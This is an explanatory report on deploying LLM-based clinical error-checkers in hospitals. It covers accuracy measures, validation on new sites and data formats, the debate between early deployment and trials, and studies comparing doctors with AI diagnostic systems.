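# Deploying AI error-checkers in hospitals: the evidence needed and validation on unseen data formats

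## What an AI error-checker does and how it is measured

An AI error-checker is software that reads a patient's record or a clinician's draft and flags likely mistakes for the clinician to accept or reject. Most recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, noted that the best LLMs often outperform physicians on benchmarks, the fixed sets of cases that researchers use to compare models, but that these gains had yet to produce measurable benefits for patients in live care. A hospital therefore has to decide whether outperforming physicians on a benchmark is reason enough to deploy a tool.

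Such a tool has many errors to catch. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 adults admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. They found a diagnostic error, meaning a missed opportunity to reach a correct and timely diagnosis, in 52 patients (15%), of whom 43 were harmed. Most of those harmed had moderate harm, such as a longer stay or an invasive procedure, but five died, were permanently disabled or faced a threat to life. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error*, an estimated 795,000 people a year die or are permanently disabled because of diagnostic error in hospitals and clinics across the United States.

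A checker cannot catch all of these errors. In the Swiss records, the most common contributing factors were failing to consider the right diagnosis, failing to order a needed test and failing to act on an important finding from the physical examination. Software that reads the record might prompt for the missing test, but it cannot detect a physical sign that nobody wrote down.

### One note, step by step

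OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives a real example from AI Consult, the checker that Penda Health uses in its Nairobi clinics. A clinician ordered a blood count and a streptococcus test, which came back negative, and entered a diagnosis of acute bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count showed a haemoglobin of 9.90 and an average red-cell volume of 58.30. Both are low and together point to anaemia with small red cells, which the diagnosis did not mention.

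Korom and colleagues report that the check starts when the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another. The record system then sends the model everything recorded in the visit so far, including free text and test results, without the patient's identifiers. Penda chose this timing by trial. Its team first considered calling the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

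The model receives the record along with a prompt, the written instructions for its task. Penda's prompt describes the clinics, summarises the relevant guidelines, defines the task and gives examples of trivial and serious problems. The model can therefore compare the note with both the medical knowledge it learned in training and the guidelines in the prompt. It returns a severity level, a reason and a suggested action. A green level appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

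For the tonsillitis note, the model flagged that the diagnosis did not address the anaemia. It suggested looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, and considering iron studies. The clinician, who remained responsible for the diagnosis, then decided to add iron deficiency anaemia. This went further than the model's response, which had given iron deficiency only as one possible cause, and the final note lists no iron studies.

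Researchers usually split the checker's job into smaller tasks. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 3,848 clinical texts for testing checkers, uses three: decide whether the text contains an error, find the sentence that contains it, and write a corrected sentence. In one example, a woman develops pain and stiffness in her hands a few days after a minor respiratory infection, and the note ends with "Methotrexate is given." A checker should pick out that sentence and replace the drug with prednisone. Scoring the tasks separately matters because a checker can flag the right note for the wrong reason. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, gave the correct verdict on 53% of the test texts but the correct sentence on only 24%.

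Some checkers only compare a note with its source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines notes that an AI drafts from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. The checker receives the transcript and the note, and must flag the note if it contains an error such as a dose that nobody mentioned or a firm diagnosis that the doctor was still considering. The paper focuses on a weakness it calls omission blindness, in which the models verify what a note contains but miss what it leaves out.

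### Diagnostic systems and older alerts

An AI error-checker judges whether a clinician's answer is correct, whereas a system that diagnoses alone produces its own answer from the patient's findings. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) argue in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* that checking is harder than answering multiple-choice exam questions. A checker has to follow the reasoning from symptoms through diagnosis to treatment and distinguish wrong decisions from unusual ones. If they are right, a high exam score is weak evidence of a model's value as a checker.

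The two kinds of system also fail differently. If a checker misses an error, the patient is about as well off as they would have been without it, as long as the clinician has not become less careful. A false flag wastes the clinician's time, and does more harm if they accept it and change a correct decision. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) therefore proposes using the models as a first screen, with human experts making the corrections.

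Hospitals have used simpler checkers, called rule-based alerts, for years. Experts write each rule in advance (this drug with that allergy, this dose with that kidney function), and the software checks the patient's data against it. These rules can work well for the cases they cover. Penda's earlier system of decision trees, together with other quality work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but it covered only some common conditions. The bigger problem is the number of alerts. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, report that physicians override as many as 95% of safety alerts, many of which are clinically irrelevant. An LLM is attractive as a replacement mainly because it can read free text and assess cases for which nobody wrote a rule. Only testing can show whether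 it raises fewer irrelevant alerts.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a hospital tries a checker on 200 notes and knows that exactly half of them contain an error. The numbers here are invented.

| | Note contains an error | Note is error-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the note | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Checker does not flag it | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Four measures come out of this table:

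- **Sensitivity** is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- **Specificity** is the share of error-free records that the checker leaves unflagged: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that point to a real error. It is 80 of 110, about 73%. Machine-learning papers call it precision.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all notes that the checker gets right, 150 of 200, or 75%.

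Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity, and whoever sets up the tool chooses the balance. Penda's team set it through the wording of the prompt. They made missing vital signs a reason for a red alert, but relaxed the standard for gaps in the patient's history after early tests produced too many pop-ups. Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common errors are, and it falls when errors are rare.

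Many papers compress all this into a single score called F1, the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × (positive predictive value × sensitivity) / (positive predictive value + sensitivity)

The checker in the table has an F1 of 0.76. A useless program that flags every note would have an F1 of 0.67, not much lower, with a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 50%. Zhang and Beheshti found real models that behaved almost like that program. They tested 15 models on notes with planted errors, which are inserted on purpose so that the answers can be scored. Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, averaged 94.2% sensitivity and 7.2% specificity. It caught nearly every error by flagging nearly every note, yet it ranked among the top three by F1 on one of the English test sets. All 15 were models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Stronger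 models may do better, but any model can have a fairly high F1 despite low specificity. A hospital should ask for both sensitivity and specificity, and be suspicious of a report that gives only one summary score.

All of these measures also require knowing which notes contain errors, and on real records that is a matter of judgement. In the study by Marx and colleagues, the two internists had the same training and used the same review form but disagreed on 48 of the 347 patients. After discussion with senior colleagues, 32 of the disputed cases counted as errors, compared with only 18 cases that both internists had called errors from the start. A checker's measured sensitivity on real records therefore depends on the reviewers' judgements.

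### Validation, data formats and adaptation

To validate a model, in the definition that Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, use, is to establish that it works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data went into it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, sort such tests by the origin of the data:

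- **Internal validation** uses the same data source as development, for example by holding back some of the records.
- **Temporal validation** uses records from the same or a similar setting but a different period.
- **External validation** tests a finished model on data from a place or source that played no part in building it.

Mansmann and Ön also count data from a later date as external. For testing how a checker handles unfamiliar records, it is more useful to separate later data from data from another hospital, because a hospital's notes from next year will mostly share this year's templates and abbreviations, and another hospital's may not.

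Collins and colleagues dislike calling a model "validated" because people take the word as a seal of approval, when it may mean only that somebody ran a test. Performance varies between places and periods, so no model can be proven valid everywhere. LLM developers also often do not disclose the training text, so outsiders cannot be sure that a public test set played no part in building the model. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge this limitation in their own results. A hospital's unpublished notes are safer to test on because they are less likely to have been in the training text.

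Data format means how clinical information is laid out: writing style, templates, codes, units, file structure, language or device output. The Nairobi blood count shows why format matters. The clinician's note gives the haemoglobin as 9.90 with no unit, and the model correctly read this as grams per decilitre. A laboratory that reports in grams per litre would give 99 for the same blood.

A change of format is one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines a shift as a difference in the joint probability *P*(*x*, *y*) between the training data and the test data, where *x* is the input and *y* is the correct output. A new template changes *x*, but *y* can also change, even for an identical note. For example, OpenAI reports that AI Consult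 at first raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. The same alerts would have been useful at a clinic that always takes them.

The two common ways to fit a model to a task or site are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting changes the instructions and examples given to the model with each note, without changing the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples from the task or site, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Penda used prompting, which makes it easy to switch to a newer or cheaper model.

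The evidence on whether hospitals should use these tools starts with arguments for deploying early and for waiting. Comparisons of doctors and AI on the same set cases come next, and they measure medical skill under simplified conditions. Tests with planted errors measure how well a tool finds errors against a known answer key, and tests on real records add the false alarms of ordinary practice. Tests at new sites and in new data formats show whether a tool stays accurate there. Where it does not, adaptation experiments show how much accuracy developers can recover with public data, which outside researchers can obtain, or with local data, the records of the hospital that will use the tool. Local validation checks accuracy at one hospital, often through a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live patient data but the clinicians treating those patients don't see its output. Only studies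 in live care can show whether clinicians with a checker make fewer mistakes and whether their patients do better. Rules and surveys come last, and they record what regulators require and what hospitals do.

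## Arguments for deploying early and for waiting

The debate is mostly about how much a hospital must know before it starts using a tool. Some doctors and researchers would deploy now because current care harms many patients. Others want every hospital to test the tool on its own patients first, and a third group wants trials to show that patients do better with it. Most of them write about medical AI in general, so their arguments don't all apply equally well to error-checkers.

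### Deploying early

Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, argues that AI should be compared with the health care patients actually get, not with an ideal system. His October 2024 essay, *Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have*, makes this argument in its title, and he repeated it in an interview on the podcast Few and Far Between (*Episode 69*, 2026). In an ideal system, patients could talk to their primary care doctor at once, but he says Americans are lucky to do so within six months. Even trainee doctors at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, do not have primary care doctors, according to Kohane. He also thinks European authorities worry so much about AI and privacy that they forget how many patients AI could help, which he calls "a real cost to patients".

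The baseline for an error-checker is the mistakes clinicians make without one. In the Swiss hospital records, 15% of patients had a diagnostic error, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. According to The Bandwidth, a newsletter on health AI, Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham uses the current workflow as the benchmark for new tools and has noted that clinicians sometimes make documentation errors about as often as the AI being evaluated. That benchmark suits software that takes over a task, such as drafting a note. A checker adds to the clinician's work and takes up time, so it has to improve on present care.

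Kohane also argues that hospitals don't keep AI out by waiting. By his estimate, over half of American doctors consult the latest models every day, largely through OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service that appears to be funded by advertising, and hospitals do not oversee this use. (He disclosed that the publisher of the journal he edits has a deal with OpenEvidence.) His estimate may be high, since *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, by the cardiologist Eric Topol, cites a March 2026 survey in which 35% of 1,700 doctors used generative AI for direct patient care. Even so, the alternative to an examined checker at many hospitals is chatbots that nobody there has examined. This is a good reason to offer doctors an official tool, but a weaker reason to skip the tests. Kohane doesn't propose skipping them. In Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*,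 he remarked that every one of these tools needs institutional review, which makes it hard to move fast.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a similar argument in a New York Times essay, *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (2026). He wants AI closely vetted if it acts without a clinician's supervision, or if it is built into a machine such as an insulin pump, where a mistake can be catastrophic and the physician can do little to check the result. When Wachter consults AI about his own patients, he reviews the answers carefully because in rare cases they are plain wrong. An error-checker whose flags a clinician can read and reject is similar to Wachter's own use, so it is one of the easier tools to justify deploying early.

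Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, went much further in an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatment that follows guidelines. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, adding a human to correct it makes the results worse. If they are right, an error-checker that waits for a doctor's approval is worse than letting the AI decide. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them. That question appeals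 to intuition. The worked example below gives part of a better answer to the essay's claim.

### Testing at each hospital

To compare a tool with present care, a hospital needs to know how well the tool works on its own patients, and results from elsewhere may be a poor guide. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) give an imaginary example in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*. Hospital A, a large referral centre, builds a system that identifies patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The system helps staff there prevent outbreaks, so a rural partner, hospital B, adopts it. It performs poorly at hospital B because the model learned its patterns under hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use, and hospital B has no such programme.

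The example shows the risk of relying on another hospital's result, but it also supports using the system at hospital A. The system works there, and its failure elsewhere is no reason to switch it off. Futoma and colleagues think that demanding tools that work everywhere often produces tools that are mediocre everywhere.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that each hospital should validate a model on its own data before deployment and repeat the test at intervals. They object that researchers often use whatever external datasets are available rather than choosing ones that resemble the patients the tool will serve. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ between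 them. Hospitals need to repeat the test because patient populations and measurement procedures change over time, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

That argument concerned prediction models, many of them trained on the records of a few hospitals. An LLM learns from a far wider range of text, so it is less likely to reflect one hospital's antibiotic policy. It can still assume the wrong policy, as Penda's checker did over blood pressure readings for children. Kohane accepts the general point. *One Patient, Many Contexts*, which he wrote with Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), describes "contextual errors", outputs that look reasonable but miss something about the patient or the setting, and says that models often underperform outside the setting they were trained in. But the paper argues that fitting models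 to each site by hand is hard to scale, and calls instead for models that adjust to a new setting by themselves.

Supporters of local testing can answer people who want trials first by pointing out that a trial also takes place at particular hospitals. Futoma and colleagues note that trial results may not hold elsewhere. A checker that helped patients in a trial could still fail on another hospital's notes.

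The practical objection is that many hospitals could not do the testing. Medical Economics' *Medicine is flying blind on AI* quotes the view that no health system in the United States is capable of validating an algorithm in clinical use. That sounds too pessimistic for a basic check on past records, but a small hospital without data staff would struggle to repeat even that check every year. If every hospital had to pass such a test, those with the fewest specialists, which might gain the most from a checker, could be the last to get one.

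### Requiring trials first

A checker can be accurate at a hospital without helping patients there, because clinicians may ignore its flags or use them to fix errors that would not have hurt anyone. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* makes this point in reply to Emanuel and Khosla, drawing on the history of quality improvement. Hospitals spent decades measuring processes, such as whether doctors followed a guideline, and expected outcomes to improve as a result. Some of these processes were strongly linked to outcomes, but hospitals widely adopted others on weak evidence. Ranji sees the same gap between process and outcome in a randomised trial of an LLM tool in Kenyan primary care, where the tool improved documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

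On this view, benchmarks can still filter out really bad tools, but they cannot identify good ones (Reiter, 2026, in *AI in Healthcare*). Most research goes little further than benchmark testing. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* cites a 2026 review of 4,667 medical AI studies, of which 88.2% were preclinical, meaning done before any use in care, and 2.4% were randomised trials. An April 2026 Nature Medicine editorial, quoted in Futurism, complained that claims of clinical impact are multiplying with no agreement on what evidence they need. In the same journal, Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg asked for more randomised trials and for patient-centred measures, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*.

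Topol wants prospective studies of LLMs that help with diagnosis or treatment. These should ideally be randomised, and at least be large and rigorous, with independent judges of the outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, asks for trials at several centres, large enough to detect a change in deaths or organ failure. Until those exist, the review recommends "cautious, monitored adoption" rather than a halt.

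Trials are slow, and models change quickly. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* calls conventional randomised trials ill-suited to clinical AI for this reason and proposes adaptive designs, which can change during the trial. Topol acknowledges the problem, noting that a comparison with physicians published in spring 2026 tested o1, an OpenAI model that was long out of date by then. He advises researchers to publish faster by posting preprints. A trial of an old model still has some value, because how often clinicians act on a flag depends partly on the clinicians, not just the model.

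Large trials are also feasible. Topol's *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* describes one that randomised nearly 16,000 patients at two Taiwanese hospitals. Deaths from any cause within 90 days were 17% lower in the group whose physicians received an AI alert based on the patient's electrocardiogram. The result does not carry over to LLMs that check notes, because the alert came from a narrow tool that only reads electrocardiograms, but it shows that researchers can test an alert by counting deaths. Some of the delay in deployment also has causes other than a shortage of evidence. Topol counts 44 randomised trials of AI assistance in colonoscopy, which consistently show that it finds more polyps, yet it is still not part of standard practice.

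### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few quantities. For every 1,000 notes that a checker reads:

Net benefit = (true flags × share acted on × benefit) − (false flags × share acted on × harm) − (all flags × cost of attention)

The average benefit of correcting one real error is set to 1, and zero means no change from care without the checker. The scale therefore already includes Kohane's comparison.

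The values in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of notes contain an error, and that the checker has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. Clinicians act on 60% of true flags and 10% of false ones. Acting on a true flag counts as a benefit of 1, acting on a false flag as a harm of 0.2, and reading any flag as a harm of 0.01. In 1,000 notes, the checker raises 45 true flags from the 50 notes with errors and 95 false flags from the other 950. The net benefit is 27 − 1.9 − 1.4 = 23.7.

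The example then moves the checker to a hospital with unfamiliar notes, where sensitivity falls to 0.7 and specificity to 0.4. The last column also assumes that clinicians there act on only 30% of true flags.

| Per 1,000 notes (invented values) | First hospital | New hospital | New hospital, clinicians act less |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| False flags | 95 | 570 | 570 |
| Benefit from true flags | 27.0 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
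| Harm from false flags | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Cost of attention | 1.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| **Net benefit** | **+23.7** | **+3.6** | **−7.0** |

Net benefit drops mainly because specificity falls. That fall alone would reduce it to about +9.5, while the fall in sensitivity alone would leave it at +17.8. The lower response in the last column is plausible because only one flag in 17 is right at the new hospital, compared with about one in three at the first, and doctors who see mostly false flags soon stop reading them. The checker breaks even at the new hospital only if clinicians act on about half of the true flags.

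Tests on a hospital's own records can show how many flags are true and how many are false, but not what share staff would act on or how much benefit or harm would follow. A trial measures the overall result, so no one has to estimate each of these separately.

A hospital may not know whether it would get the outcome in the first column or the last. With these values, switching the checker on at once has a positive expected benefit if the chance of the first column is above 23%, which is an argument for deploying early. But this threshold depends heavily on the harm of a wrongly accepted flag, which accuracy tests do not measure. If that harm is 1, meaning that changing a correct decision is as bad as leaving an error in place, the two outcomes become +16.1 and −52.6, and the chance must be above 77%.

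The hospital can also delay deployment to test the checker locally. With a harm of 0.2 and an even chance that either column applies, deploying at once yields about 8.4 per 1,000 notes on average. Testing first yields nothing during the test and an average of about 11.9 afterwards, because the test reveals which column applies and the hospital drops the checker if it fails. The test is worth the wait if it takes less than about 29% of the time for which the hospital would use the tool, or three and a half months for a model it expects to replace after a year. A few weeks of local testing is well within that limit. A two-year trial is too long for one hospital acting alone, and the case for running one is that many hospitals can use the result. Close monitoring after launch weakens the case for testing first, because the hospital would discover that the checker was failing and stop using it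 anyway.

*AI as an intervention* proposes a similar order of work for different reasons. It judges AI by its effect on patients, but because randomised trials are expensive, it recommends running a silent trial first.

The formula is also relevant to Emanuel and Khosla's claim that human correction makes AI worse. If a hospital acts on every flag automatically, so that nobody spends time reading them, net benefit rises slightly at the first hospital, from 23.7 to 26, but falls to −79 at the new one. Having clinicians filter the flags slightly reduces net benefit when the checker is accurate but prevents a great deal of harm when it isn't, so a hospital should not remove them based on results from somewhere else.

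The formula leaves out some effects. Clinicians may become less careful when they expect software to catch their mistakes. A flag can also affect other patients. Ranji warns that AI may speed up one person's diagnosis "at the cost of impeding diagnosis for everyone". If a checker prompts many extra scans, people who already need a scan wait longer.

### Delay and responsibility

Some advocates of early deployment also make a moral argument. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, writes that withholding generative AI from poorer countries will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving intervention. The argument has force where patients would otherwise have no doctor. But a delay deprives patients only of the net benefit they would have had in the meantime. They lose nothing if there is no net benefit, and the delay protects them if the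 AI does more harm than good. Anyone who says that delay causes deaths is therefore assuming the benefit that trials are supposed to establish.

A better version of the argument for deploying early is that hospitals notice the harm a checker causes more easily than the harm it could have prevented. If a doctor follows a false flag and a patient suffers, there is a record of it and perhaps a lawsuit, but when a patient suffers from a mistake that an unused checker would have caught, nobody traces the injury to the committee that postponed the purchase. A hospital that counts only the harm it can see will wait too long. If a hospital doesn't know whether a checker helps, it can fairly start by switching it on in half of its wards, chosen at random. This denies nobody a known benefit and lets the hospital find out. Arjun Manrai, a senior author of the comparison with o1, takes its results as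 grounds for this kind of step. "The science has reached a point where trials are justified," he wrote, in a passage that Topol quotes.

Once the checker is running, someone has to be responsible for its flags. The obvious choice is the clinician, who makes the final decision, and regulation and liability already assume a supervising human, according to epocrates' summary of the JAMA essay. But in an interview excerpted in Stanford Law School's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to leave the doctor "holding the bag" when the AI goes wrong, if it was right the last 20 times and the doctor has learned to trust it.

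Doctors, hospitals and developers should each be responsible for what they control. At the first hospital in the example, where a third of flags are right, a doctor who ignores a clear, correct flag should have to explain why. At the new hospital, a doctor who ignores the same flag has just dismissed 16 false ones. The hospital bears most of the blame in that case, because it chose the tool, set its threshold and could have measured how often it was wrong. If a doctor follows a false flag and could have seen the mistake by rereading the note, the doctor shares the blame. If checking the flag would have taken 20 minutes that the shift did not allow, whoever planned the work is mainly at fault. Developers are responsible for weaknesses they knew about and did not disclose.

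A hospital is still responsible if it leaves doctors to use chatbots on their own phones. Kohane's interviewer suggested that hospitals might escape responsibility if they did not know about such use, and Kohane thought this fairly described how hospitals reason. That reasoning is ethically poor, because a hospital that has good reason to suspect the practice has chosen not to find out.

Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose requiring a licence for autonomous clinical AI, as for doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Even with a licensed tool, each hospital would need someone to review the flags that doctors ignored or wrongly followed, with the authority to switch the checker off. Few hospitals are ready to do this. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* reports that few institutions can state the level of performance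 at which they would reassess a tool, and that almost none have clear lines of accountability.

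## Doctors and AI compared on the same cases

Most claims that AI now diagnoses as well as physicians come from experiments in which both work through the same written cases. Some compare an AI working alone with doctors working alone. Others give an AI to some of the doctors and compare them with the rest, which is closer to how a hospital would use an error-checker. AI looks much more impressive in the first kind than in the second.

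### AI alone against doctors alone

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one of the widest reported leads over doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, whereas MAI-DxO chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the answers arrive. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in detail.

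The researchers used 304 teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each starts with a description of the patient in two or three sentences, such as a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, swelling and bleeding around the tonsils do not improve with antibiotics. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests by name, or commit to one final diagnosis. A separate LLM, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. For example, it gives the result of a complete blood count but refuses a request for "blood work" as too vague.

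Participants often ordered tests that the published case did not mention. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, so participants could tell they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies judged eight possibly inappropriate and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

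Another LLM, OpenAI's o3, scored each final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. o3 also powered the best version of MAI-DxO, so it might have scored answers like its own too generously. Physicians checked its scoring by grading 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with o3 only five times, and in four of those o3 had been too strict.

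The test also adds up what each diagnosis would have cost. Otherwise, an AI could do well by ordering every available scan. Questions and physical examination count as one $300 visit until the participant orders a medical test. Software matches each medical test to a standard billing code and takes the price from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one LLM play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another picks tests to distinguish between them, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With ordinary instructions, o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The MAI-DxO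 panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The researchers recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors typed questions to the same gatekeeper, with no time limit, and each completed an average of 36 of the 56 most recent cases. They were barred from search engines, language models and other online medical sources because the published answers were online. They averaged 19.9% correct at a cost of $2,963 per case, and the best doctor reached 41%. MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at $2,396 per case, or 85.5% with a more expensive setting. With ordinary instructions, o3 scored 78.6% at $7,850 per case, so MAI-DxO's panel mainly reduced the cost.

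Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that doctors normally have textbooks and colleagues to consult, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. The 2026 paper partly addresses the first objection and adds 325 records of patients admitted through an emergency department. The table combines figures from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

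| Cases | Doctors correct | MAI-DxO correct |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references | 22% | 83% |
| Journal cases, doctors with textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency department records | 47% | 80% |

Access to references closed less than a quarter of the gap, so the ban on looking things up was not the main reason the doctors scored lower. The gap was smaller on the emergency records, which are more typical of hospital work. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the doctors worked without colleagues. As EconoTimes points out, Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with specialist teams. A generalist who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, and the answer key comes from doctors who examined the patient and could call on specialists. The low scores therefore measure how one generalist does alone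 through a chat window, which is well below what a hospital achieves.

Brodeur and colleagues published a comparison in Science in April 2026 that relied less on teaching cases. They tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Besides training scenarios, they used the charts of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to M3 Global Research. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the team graded diagnoses at three points, from triage, when staff first decide how urgent a case is, to hospital admission. Two internists received the same text as the model, and the doctors who graded the answers did not know which came from the AI.

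At triage, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the better of the two internists (figures also given in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). This is a difference of nine patients out of 76. The model's advantage was clearest early on, when information was scarce. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests using such models for second opinions at that stage. Adam Rodman, a senior author, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that he had expected the experiment not to work that well.

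The emergency charts are better evidence for a hospital than the teaching cases, because nobody had edited them for readers. But the comparison was with internists, not emergency doctors, who at triage have to rule out whatever could kill the patient in the next few hours and often leave the exact diagnosis to someone else. By the time patients were admitted, their charts also contained results from tests that the treating doctors had chosen because they already suspected something, so a model given those results benefits from the doctors' reasoning.

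According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao and colleagues found that LLMs were highly accurate on final diagnoses but did worse at the earlier step of producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. This is compatible with Brodeur's result, because a model can name the correct disease and still leave out alternatives that a careful doctor would want to exclude. An error-checker needs to be good at identifying those alternatives, because failing to consider the right diagnosis was among the most common causes of error in the Swiss hospital records.

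### Scoring the harm in the advice

Medical advice can be dangerous even when the diagnosis is right. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs for this problem. They took 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Specialists rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm it could cause. The researchers then scored 31 LLMs on the actions they recommended and those they left out.

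The worst model made severely harmful errors in 22.2% of cases. About three quarters of the models' errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. The best models were still safer than generalist physicians, by 9.7 percentage points on the study's measure. Scores on existing benchmarks of AI ability and medical knowledge correlated only moderately with safety (0.61 to 0.64). They account for roughly 40% of the variation in safety between models, so a hospital should not choose a checker by these scores.

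Omissions, which make up a high share of the errors, do less harm when the AI is a checker than when it is in charge, because the clinician may still order a necessary test that the checker leaves off its list of suggestions. But a clinician who sees no flag may take that as a sign that nothing is missing. Hospitals should tell clinicians that the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a plan is complete.

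### Doctors with AI against doctors without it

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether doctors diagnose better with AI. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. Graders scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each possibility, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone, however, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

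Rodman, who also worked on this trial, told the New York Times that doctors did not listen to the AI when it disagreed with them. His colleague Jonathan Chen noticed that many used it like a search engine for narrow questions, and few realised that they could paste in the whole case. An error-checker such as Penda's avoids the second problem by sending the record to the model automatically, but doctors may still ignore the model when it disagrees with them.

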